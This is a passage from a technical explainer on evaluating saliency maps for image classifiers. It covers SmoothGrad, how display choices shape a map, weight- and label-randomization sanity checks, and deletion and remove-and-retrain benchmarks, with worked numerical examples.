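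The image affects the gradient only through nine on-off switches, since no pixel value appears in this formula. In a flat region, where all the pixels are equal, $z$ is the brightness times the sum of the weights, so the switches are either all on or all off. Every flat region therefore gets the same entry, whatever its brightness. Near an edge, some switches may differ from the others, which changes the entry.

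Take a filter with arbitrary weights that no one has trained:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ -2 & -1 & 3 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let every row of the image run from a dark area of 0.2 to a bright area of 0.8, with the edge between columns 3 and 4. Because all the rows are alike, only the filter's column totals matter, and these are −2, 2 and 1. The minus signs in the formula mean that −2 multiplies the pixel to the right, 2 the pixel itself and 1 the pixel to the left. In column 3 this gives

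$$z = -2 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.2 = -1.0$$

so the ReLUs in that column are off. All the others are on.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum $z$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ReLU | on | on | off | on | on | on |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise level 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.02 | −0.62 | 2.24 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
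| Plain gradient, all weights negated | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The entry for column 4 is 3 because the ReLUs in column 3 are off, which removes the −2 and leaves 2 + 1. Far from the edge, every entry is 1, in both the dark and bright areas. Negating every weight makes the filter respond to the opposite pattern, but the map still marks the same edge, now against a background of zeros.

The effect persists under SmoothGrad, which replaces each switch with the share of noisy copies in which that ReLU is on. The noise in $z$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 times the length of the filter, about 0.48, so the ReLUs in column 3 are on in 2% of copies, compared with 66% in the flat dark area and 95% in the flat bright area. The edge remains the strongest feature of the map. Adebayo and colleagues likewise found that both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad acted like edge detectors on this kind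 of network.

Not every edge shows up in the map. If the bright side were 0.28 instead of 0.8, no ReLU would switch off and the plain gradient would be 1 everywhere. With a filter whose weights are all positive, every ReLU stays on in any picture without black areas, so the map is blank however many edges the picture has. In a deep network, the gradient at a pixel also depends on the weights of all the later layers, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" there. Their derivation proves that a network can produce an outline without having learned anything, but not that the outlines in a trained network's maps arise this way.

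### From numbers to a picture

Smilkov and colleagues warn in the SmoothGrad paper that the choice of how to turn a saliency map's numbers into colours can have a large effect on the impression the map gives.

The first decision is how to merge the three colour channels. If a pixel's derivatives are +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, averaging them gives 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant, while taking the largest absolute value gives 3 and the pixel appears bright. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) discuss four such rules in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, a study of classifiers that detect damaged grain, and point out that some discard the sign.

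Later steps can change the picture even more. The example below uses six invented pixels from a photograph of a black ball on a white background, which the classifier labels "ball". The entries on the ball are negative because brightening the ball would reduce its contrast with the background and lower the score. One background pixel has an extreme entry. The lower rows give each pixel's brightness in the finished picture as a percentage of the maximum.

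| | Background | Background | Shadow | Ball, centre | Ball, rim | Background, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value (0 black, 1 white) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Map entry | 1 | −2 | 4 | −10 | −8 | 50 |
| Absolute value, no cap | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 100 |
| Absolute value, capped at 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Negative entries deleted, capped at 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
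| Multiplied by the image, absolute value, capped at 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The classifier, the photograph and the gradient are the same in every row. Depending on the display, the ball is dim, bright or invisible.

Capping makes the ball visible. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that without a cap the picture may be almost entirely black. They recommend capping at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, that cap draws about 500 pixels at full brightness, however much their values differ. In the table, the entry for the extreme pixel is five times the entry for the centre of the ball, but after capping the two look the same. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) goes further and also sets everything below the 80th percentile to the minimum, which guarantees a mostly dark picture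 with a few bright areas, even if the original importance was spread widely.

Taking absolute values suits photographs where the object may be lighter or darker than its surroundings. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. They suggest the reason is that gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background. *LibraGrad* (2024) deletes negative entries instead, and in the table this deletes the ball.

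Dropping the signs can also hide differences between networks. In *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the work by Adebayo and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) looked at Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits as a network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. The maps hardly seemed to change when shown in absolute values. When positive and negative entries had separate colours, parts of an 8 visibly changed sign and its continuous strokes broke up. They did not claim that this makes the maps trustworthy, and they called for more work on how viewers read them.

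Most programs also rescale each map separately, which can hide differences in sensitivity. If every entry in one photograph's map were a hundredth of the corresponding entry in another's, a program that capped each map at its own 99th percentile would draw identical pictures, even though one classifier score would be a hundred times as sensitive as the other. Tětková and colleagues avoid this by using one scale for a whole set of images. Separate rescaling also affects comparisons between noise levels, because averaging over noise shrinks the entries and the display then enlarges them again.

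Multiplying a saliency map by the image removes a black ball from the map, because the ball's pixel values are 0. If pixel values instead run from −1 for black to 1 for white, the ball reappears and a mid-grey shadow disappears, because mid-grey is now 0.

Multiplying a saliency map by the image can also make the map look sharper than it is. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black-and-white edge in the photograph produces an edge in the product even if the map itself has none. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers in place of a gradient and found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was empty. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied an MNIST digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers and found that the absolute values of the two products had an average rank correlation of 0.42, even after excluding the black pixels, which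 are zero in both. A person could easily mistake this shared structure for agreement between two explanations.

### Choosing what looks right

Besides the edges and display settings that affect a single map, selection affects which maps, methods and photographs people see. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how researchers judged SmoothGrad and its predecessors mainly by eye while developing them. The practice was common. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable.

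Suppose researchers try ten methods and keep the one whose maps best match the objects in their test photographs. That method might reveal what the classifier uses, or it might draw the objects regardless of what the classifier uses. Its maps will look good either way, because the researchers chose it for how its maps looked. The same problem applies to SmoothGrad's noise level, which its inventors also chose by eye.

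Recent studies include cases where a map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness, meaning how well it shows what the classifier relies on. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on brain-tumour scans with an extra objective that favours Grad-CAM maps that stay consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map then fell on the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. But on three tests of how the classifier's output changes when the highlighted areas are removed or restored, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Better agreement with the tumour is not necessarily an improvement here, because earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour is enough to predict its type in this dataset.

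In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the tidier maps were less faithful. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, marked the fingers tightly, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM did better on every measure of faithfulness. Hiding everything outside the area marked by Grad-CAM++ cut the network's confidence by 97% on average, because the network also used the surrounding area.

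The choice of photographs also matters, because many test images show one large object near the middle. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) measured how often the brightest pixel of a map falls on the object. They also tested a rule that always points at the centre of the image.

| Share of hits | Centre of the image | Plain gradient, VGG16 | Plain gradient, ResNet-50 |
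|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, all images | 69.6% | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| PASCAL VOC, difficult images | 42.4% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| COCO, all images | 27.8% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| COCO, difficult images | 19.5% | 31.4% | 29.4% |

On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the centre rule scores only 3 to 7 percentage points below the plain gradient, although it uses neither the picture nor the classifier. The gradient's lead is roughly twice as large or more on the difficult images, so its maps carry some information about where objects are. But we learn little about a map from a hit on an easy photograph.

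A map can also highlight the right object without being faithful to the classifier. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) use ducks as an example. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and often don't show the feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a duck's foot. Choe and colleagues prove that no brightness threshold can then separate the duck from the background, even on a map that scores each patch by its exact strength as evidence. If a classifier had learned these associations, a faithful map of it would highlight some of the water too.

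The viewer makes the last selection when interpreting the map. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A viewer who believes the classifier uses the bird can take a bright beak as evidence that it has learned about beaks, a bright branch as evidence that it also uses context, and a few dots in the sky as noise. Each reading may be correct, but a viewer who can explain every possible map has learned nothing from this one. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in inkblots, and ask researchers to state hypotheses that could turn out false. For the bird, this means writing down before looking which map would count against the idea that the classifier uses it.

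### When plausibility is useful

A map's appearance still matters, because a map that nobody can read explains nothing. Leavitt and Morcos themselves prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one when the two are otherwise equal. Chaszczewicz adds that people may in practice use these maps by looking at them, in which case a good score on a metric isn't enough and researchers also need to test the conclusions people draw by eye.

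This defence holds once other evidence has established what the classifier uses. If removing the bird changes the classifier's answer and removing the branch doesn't, a clean picture of the bird communicates this well, and it is reasonable to choose the more legible of two equally faithful maps. Without such evidence, legibility only makes a mistaken explanation more persuasive. The claim that the maps communicate well also needs support, and *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI provide evidence from an evaluation with people. Maps can also do harm, as in an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) where maps made without the classifier left people worse at predicting its answers than no maps at all.

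*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that the most insightful maps may be those whose brightest point lies outside the object, because they indicate that the classifier is using something unexpected, such as the background. But as Nauta and colleagues explain, an odd map may be due to an odd classifier or to a faulty explanation method, and looking at the map cannot show which. To find out, someone has to change the suspicious area and see whether the classifier's output changes. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) combines a test of how well a map agrees with human-drawn boxes and a test of which regions matter to the classifier. If a map does badly on the first but well on the second, the classifier has probably learned a cue that works but that people wouldn't expect.

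Such checks work only if people also apply them to maps that look right. Someone who runs them only when a map highlights the sky will catch some classifiers that rely on the sky but miss those whose maps highlight the bird. Choosing methods for their tidy maps makes this worse, because it removes the odd patches that would have prompted a check.

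## Does the map change when the model's weights or labels are randomized?

One way to test a saliency map, whether or not it looks tidy, is to replace the classifier's weights with random numbers and make the map again. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so if the map of a bird stays the same, it did not depend on that learning. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea, one that randomizes the weights and one that randomizes the training labels. Neither test requires knowing which pixels the network really uses, and researchers still apply them to new methods.

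### Randomizing the weights

The first test compares two saliency maps for the same photograph and class, one made with the trained network and one made after some of its weights are replaced with random numbers. The cascading version randomizes one layer at a time, starting with the top layer, which produces the class scores, and working down towards the pixels. Each randomized layer stays random, so by the last step nothing the network learned remains. The independent version randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which helps to show which layers a map depends on.

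Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, one for each block of layers. They also used small convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

They compared the maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations, calculated with and without the signs of the entries. A rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the ImageNet maps, they added SSIM, the measure of local visual structure, and a correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map. As a baseline for unrelated pairs, they compared the plain-gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four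 averages were within 0.002 of zero.

### Training on shuffled labels

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 may carry the label 7. A network of the same design trains on these images until it predicts the shuffled labels of more than 95% of them. It can do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The program then makes maps of the same test images with both this network and one trained on the true labels.

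Adebayo and colleagues use CT scans to explain the purpose of randomizing labels. If a model trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanation as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the explanation could not show how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

A large change in the map is harder to interpret here than in the first test, because the two networks come from separate training runs. Woerl and colleagues found that smoothed gradient maps differ a great deal even between networks trained on identical labels. A useful control would be a second network trained on the true labels from another random start. If its map differs from the first network's as much as the map from the network trained on shuffled labels does, the difference is little evidence that the labels affect the map. The control matters less when the map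 does not change, since retraining can only add to the differences.

### What happened to each method

The table gives the outcomes that Adebayo and colleagues describe, except for SmoothGrad under random weights. That entry follows Mucsányi and colleagues, who judged from the published pictures that SmoothGrad passes the test, though its map comes to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector.

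| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Changes, but a noisy outline remains | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becoming more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Image still visible, signs scrambled | Image still visible, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still counts as positive |

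Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed to change under random weights. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same picture with trained weights as with completely random ones. Adebayo and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which requires no learned weights. In 2020 they corrected a bug in their Guided Backpropagation experiments, and their conclusions stayed the same.

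Whether a method passes depends on the measure. Grad-CAM counts as a pass, yet its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed among the highest, close to those of Guided Backpropagation. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, and the bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomized. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves for these two methods coincide with the plain gradient's, so all three would pass on signed correlation, but these two would fail on visual inspection.

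### Why the shape can outlast the signs

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients can still show the photograph after the weights are randomized, largely because both methods multiply by the image. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that gradient times input displayed the bird in the input image no matter which layer of VGG-19 was randomized. SmoothGrad doesn't ordinarily multiply by the image, but its map can also keep its shape when the top layers are randomized.

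The top layer of most classifiers takes a weighted sum of features that the layers below have computed. Write $\varphi_k$ for feature $k$ and $v_k$ for its weight in the class score. The SmoothGrad entry for pixel $i$ is then

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i = \sum_k v_k\, G_{ik}, \qquad G_{ik} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \varphi_k(x+z)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $G_{ik}$ is the average slope of feature $k$ with respect to the pixel. Randomizing the top layer replaces every $v_k$ but leaves every $G_{ik}$ alone. If the new weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the new entry has mean zero and a standard deviation of

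$$\tau \sqrt{\sum_k G_{ik}^2}$$

The sign of the entry is therefore random, but its typical size still depends on the trained layers. A pixel that no feature responds to stays dark, and one that many features respond to strongly usually stays bright.

For example, an invented network with two features and five pixels has trained weights of 2 and 1 and random weights of −1 and 0.5.

| | Sky | Sky | Wing | Branch | Beak |
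|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope of feature 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average slope of feature 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Map with trained top layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Map with random top layer | 0.05 | −0.1 | −4 | −1.5 | 1 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.1 when signs are kept and 0.6 when absolute values are taken. A display of absolute values would show a bird and a branch against a dark sky for both networks, although the second network's predictions are useless. Both are correct SmoothGrad maps of their networks, so the method itself has not failed.

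This may also explain why the SmoothGrad maps in *FedXCrop* changed so little when the final classification layer was randomized, if the paper's rank correlation ignored signs.

### Does the photograph leave room for a different map?

A map may also stay the same because the trained and untrained networks ought to have similar maps. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) start with an MNIST image, which contains only a digit. An untrained network can still respond to the digit because random convolutions pick up structure in an image. If the trained network responds to it too, a perfect method would highlight the digit for both networks. ImageNet photographs may pose the same problem, since many show a single centred object.

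They put the point in terms of cause and effect. The task determines which images a researcher looks at, and it also determines what the trained network has learned. The choice of task can therefore distort a comparison that is meant to isolate the effect of the network. Their corrected version averages over the tasks from which an image $x$ could have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left(\text{map}(x; M_t) - \text{map}(x; M')\right) \Pr(t \mid x)$$

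Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the untrained one. The original test keeps only one term of this sum.

Yona and Greenfeld added a second task to the average by deleting the bottom half of half the MNIST images and training a network to tell which images were incomplete. An intact digit could come from either task, but only half the images in the new task are intact. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, digit recognition therefore gets a weight of two thirds and the new task one third. Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for an untrained network as for the digit recognizer, but a clearly different map for the network trained to detect missing halves. The average difference between the maps of trained and untrained networks is not zero, so the claim that the method ignores the network is false.

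Two further experiments used images for which the right map was roughly known. In the first, some MNIST images had a rectangle or a hollow circle added. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In the second, each image consisted of two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always belonged to a photograph from one fixed group of five classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In the published examples, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the part that determined the label, while the maps of networks without this training marked both photographs.

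These experiments are small, and they compare example maps by eye, without scoring how well the maps fit. They also don't show that Guided Backpropagation suits every task. A doctor who gets the same bone picture from a trained network and a random one can't use it to tell whether the network learned anything, even if the method's maps would depend on the network in another task. Yona and Greenfeld do show that failing on one task doesn't prove a method fails in general. They did not test SmoothGrad, but their objection doesn't depend on the method. If a SmoothGrad map of a photograph with one large object barely changes, it might be correct for both networks.

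### What survives below a random top

Randomizing the weights from the top layer down leaves the lower layers trained until the end. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that these layers still shape what the network responds to, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure.

Part of their argument is purely logical. If the trained lower layers $\varphi$ do not respond to some pixel, the full network $g(\varphi(x))$ cannot respond to it either, whether the upper part $g$ is trained or random. An accurate method must therefore give that pixel a low value in both cases, and only an inaccurate one could make the two maps completely different. As an example, they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and applied LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in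 turn until it reaches the pixels. Across five random draws, faces, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick remained marked, while a lake and a lawn remained unmarked.

Skip connections preserve even more. Networks such as ResNet pass a copy of each block's input around the block and add it to the block's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in the last part of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores for an image still correlated strongly with the original scores, because most of the signal had gone around the random layer. They approximate the network as a sum:

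$$f(x) \approx A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the random weights and $B$ doesn't depend on them. Since SmoothGrad is linear, its map also splits into a part for $A$ and a part for $B$, and the part for $B$ must stay the same. A method that changed its map completely in this case would be wrong about a network that had hardly changed.

Their third argument covers networks without skip connections. Suppose $n_L$ units have strong activations and $n_S$ units have weak ones, at least $K$ times weaker, and all of them feed into one unit through random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total equals or exceeds it is at most

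$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this limit is about 6%, so the parts of the image that strongly activated the trained layers will usually dominate the random layers too. The guarantee is weaker when weak units far outnumber strong ones. With a hundred weak units for every strong one, the limit rises to 35%, above the 25% for two groups of equal size and strength.

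This third argument doesn't carry over to SmoothGrad as easily as the other two. To get from activations to saliency maps, Binder and colleagues assume that an input that contributes more to a unit also gets a larger value in the map. This holds for gradient times input and some forms of LRP, but not for the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

Randomizing the layers from bottom to top, instead of top to bottom, avoids most of these problems. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Randomizing just one layer, at the top or the bottom, reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance, about 0.1%. Yet every method's maps changed more when randomization started at the bottom, including those of Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected when it started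 at the top. Two networks can therefore both classify at chance while one still produces maps much like the original network's. However, the ranking of the methods changed only slightly, so the order of randomization does not fully explain why some methods do better than others.

### Why speckled maps do well

The calibration against random noise contains an awkward fact. If two unrelated maps score close to zero, and a low score counts as success, random noise passes the test almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for SSIM, which includes the factor

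$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Adding unrelated noise to each map raises the variances in the denominator but not the covariance in the numerator, so the score falls.

Take two maps with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, and ignore $C$. The factor is 0.6. If each map also contains independent speckle with a variance of 1, it becomes

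$$\frac{2 \times 0.6}{2 + 2} = 0.3$$

The speckled method now looks twice as sensitive to the weights, though the part the two maps share has not changed. Binder and colleagues think this is why gradient maps do so well in these tests. They expect SmoothGrad to benefit too, but less, because it is smoother. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests a related cause: randomizing the weights may make a network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients.

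The number of noisy copies also affects SmoothGrad's result. Suppose the speckle in the last example is sampling error from 50 copies. With 5,000 copies, its variance would be a hundredth as large, and the factor would rise from 0.30 to 0.59. SmoothGrad would then appear much less sensitive to the weights, even though the network, the image and the random weights were the same. A researcher could therefore make SmoothGrad appear to pass the test more convincingly by using too few copies.

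A simple control is to compare two SmoothGrad maps of the unaltered network, each made with fresh noise. With 50 copies in this example, the two maps would score $2/4 = 0.5$ even though the network is the same. A score of 0.3 after randomization should therefore be judged against 0.5 rather than 1. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 gives 0.6, the score the maps would have without the speckle.

Binder and colleagues had a further reason to distrust rankings based on randomization scores. Using 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the plain gradient on this test, but the randomization test had ranked the plain gradient higher. They acknowledge that blurring regions has problems of its own, so the disagreement can't show which test is right. They conclude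 that a randomization score can be used to judge whether the weights affect the map at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström and colleagues propose two replacements. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomization test"), reduces speckle before comparing the maps. It makes 50 noisy copies of the image, with noise at 20% of the pixel range, and averages the resulting maps separately for the original and randomized networks. It then calculates the SSIM between the two averages.

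Applied to the signed plain gradient, this procedure is the ordinary weight test of SmoothGrad with 50 copies, so the result is direct evidence about SmoothGrad. The averaged gradient maps of the original and randomized networks resembled each other much more than the unaveraged ones did. Guided Backpropagation's scores barely changed. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. These reductions are small, so speckle accounts for only part of the gap.

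What the increase means depends on whether speckle is noise, which is unsettled. If it is, the plain gradient scored better partly because of noise, and SmoothGrad's lower sensitivity is closer to the truth. If speckle describes the network, averaging has removed some of the differences between networks. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing speckle before a test might bias the result. They also note that the procedure makes SmoothGrad harder to distinguish from the method it smooths. For signed maps, averaging SmoothGrad maps made with 10% noise over copies of the image with 20% noise gives the same expected map as a single SmoothGrad with about 22% noise.

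The second test, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison between maps. It measures how varied the entries of each map are, using the entropy of their histogram. If $p_i$ is the share of entries that fall into bin $i$, the entropy and the score are

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be less orderly. Suppose 90% of the entries in the trained network's map fall in one bin and 10% in another, for an entropy of 0.33. If the random network's entries spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. The actual test used 100 bins.

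By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. No method ranked best in all four combinations of network and dataset. In some, SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a control that assigned random numbers to the pixels.

However, a histogram records how many entries have each value, not where they are. If randomizing the weights moved every bright pixel from the bird to the sky, the histogram could stay the same, and the score would then be zero. A map that kept the bird's outline and only gained some grain would get a positive score. Dividing by the trained map's entropy also raises the scores of methods whose trained maps have low entropy, which may partly explain Guided Backpropagation's high rank.

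Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's scores stay steady under trivial disturbances and change under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is ideal, Efficient MPRT averaged 0.65, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and the original 0.61 over 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods. The revisions are slightly more reliable than the original, but none of the three is reliable enough to rank methods that score closely.

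### What a pass is worth

SmoothGrad maps change when the model's weights or labels are randomized, so they do not depend on the image alone. If any change counts as a pass, SmoothGrad passes the test. But in the experiments of Hedström and colleagues, every method passed by this standard, including Guided Backpropagation, whose earlier failure made the test famous. Passing therefore no longer distinguishes SmoothGrad from Guided Backpropagation.

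*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both tests necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. The work on ResNets and single-object images qualifies the claim that they are necessary, because a map has to change only if the randomization changed what the network responds to in that image. The tests are not sufficient because a method can pass them without explaining anything. For example, a program could add up a network's weights, use the total to start a random number generator, and fill the map with its output. Any change to the weights would give a completely different map, so the method would rank at or near the top by SSIM.

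Researchers still conclude too much when a method passes this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a classifier with built-in saliency maps and finds that they change greatly when its layers are randomized. It takes this change as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights, and they could do so while still marking the wrong regions.

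The two-pixel classifier shows how this can happen with SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad map captures the gentle trend in the first pixel but misses the ripple in the second, even though the ripple can decide the class. Replacing all of the classifier's constants with random numbers changes the slope of the trend and therefore the map, so SmoothGrad passes the test. Randomizing a whole network or a whole layer cannot reveal an omission like this, because it also changes everything the map does respond to.

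## Does the prediction depend on the highlighted pixels?

We can also test a saliency map by changing the image while keeping the network fixed, the reverse of a randomization test. If a map marks a bird's beak as important, hiding the beak should lower the score for that bird more than hiding an equal area of sky. Many numerical comparisons of saliency maps rest on this idea, and it addresses the usual question about a map, whether the prediction depends on the highlighted pixels. The difficulty is that removed pixels have to be replaced with something else.

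### Deletion tests

A deletion test ranks the pixels of an image from the highest map entry to the lowest. A program replaces the top pixels with a filler, such as the average colour of the dataset, runs the classifier on the altered image and records the score of the original class. It repeats this with the next pixels in the ranking until it has replaced the whole image. The deletion score is the average of the recorded scores. A better map should make the class score fall earlier, which lowers this average.

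Take an invented classifier with four pixels in a row and the score

$$S(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$$

Every pixel in the image has the value 1, and removing a pixel sets it to 0. A map that ranks the pixels correctly gives the removal order 1, 2, 3, 4, from left to right. A poor map gives the order 3, 1, 4, 2, so the second most important pixel is removed last.

| Number of pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
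|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Poor map | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Correct map, classifier upset by jumps | 10 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Poor map, classifier upset by jumps | 10 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2.2 |

The test works for the original classifier. The lower half of the table covers a second classifier, which gives the intact image the same score but lowers the score by 2 wherever a bright pixel sits beside a blank one. Training could produce such a classifier if neighbouring pixels had similar values in every training image, because it would never have determined how the score should respond to these jumps. The poor map scatters its holes, which creates more jumps and so gives it the better result. For this classifier, the test measures the effect of the jumps as well as the loss of the covered pixels.

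Real networks react to holes far more strongly than this. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Another ResNet-50, trained on such images from the start, reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, and about five sixths of the fall came from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

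### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), on that comparison. They train a network, make a map for every training and test image, and replace the top-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on altered images, its accuracy should no longer fall merely because the test images are altered. If its accuracy is still low, the replaced pixels must have carried information about the class.

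They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). For each combination of dataset, method and share of pixels removed, they trained five networks and averaged the results. The SmoothGrad variants used 15 noisy copies per image. As controls, they removed pixels chosen at random or by a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. On intact images, the networks reached 66.7% accuracy for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101. A lower number in the table means a better map.

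| Accuracy after removing | Birdsnap, 10% | Birdsnap, 50% | Birdsnap, 90% | Food-101, 10% | Food-101, 50% | Food-101, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 60.1% | 51.1% | 38.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Sobel edge filter | 59.7% | 56.3% | 44.3% | 81.2% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 62.1% | 58.3% | 56.1% | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.4% | 65.3% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
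| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.9% | 33.0% | 12.4% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 41.7% | 33.2% | 9.2% | 79.6% | 67.4% | 15.7% |

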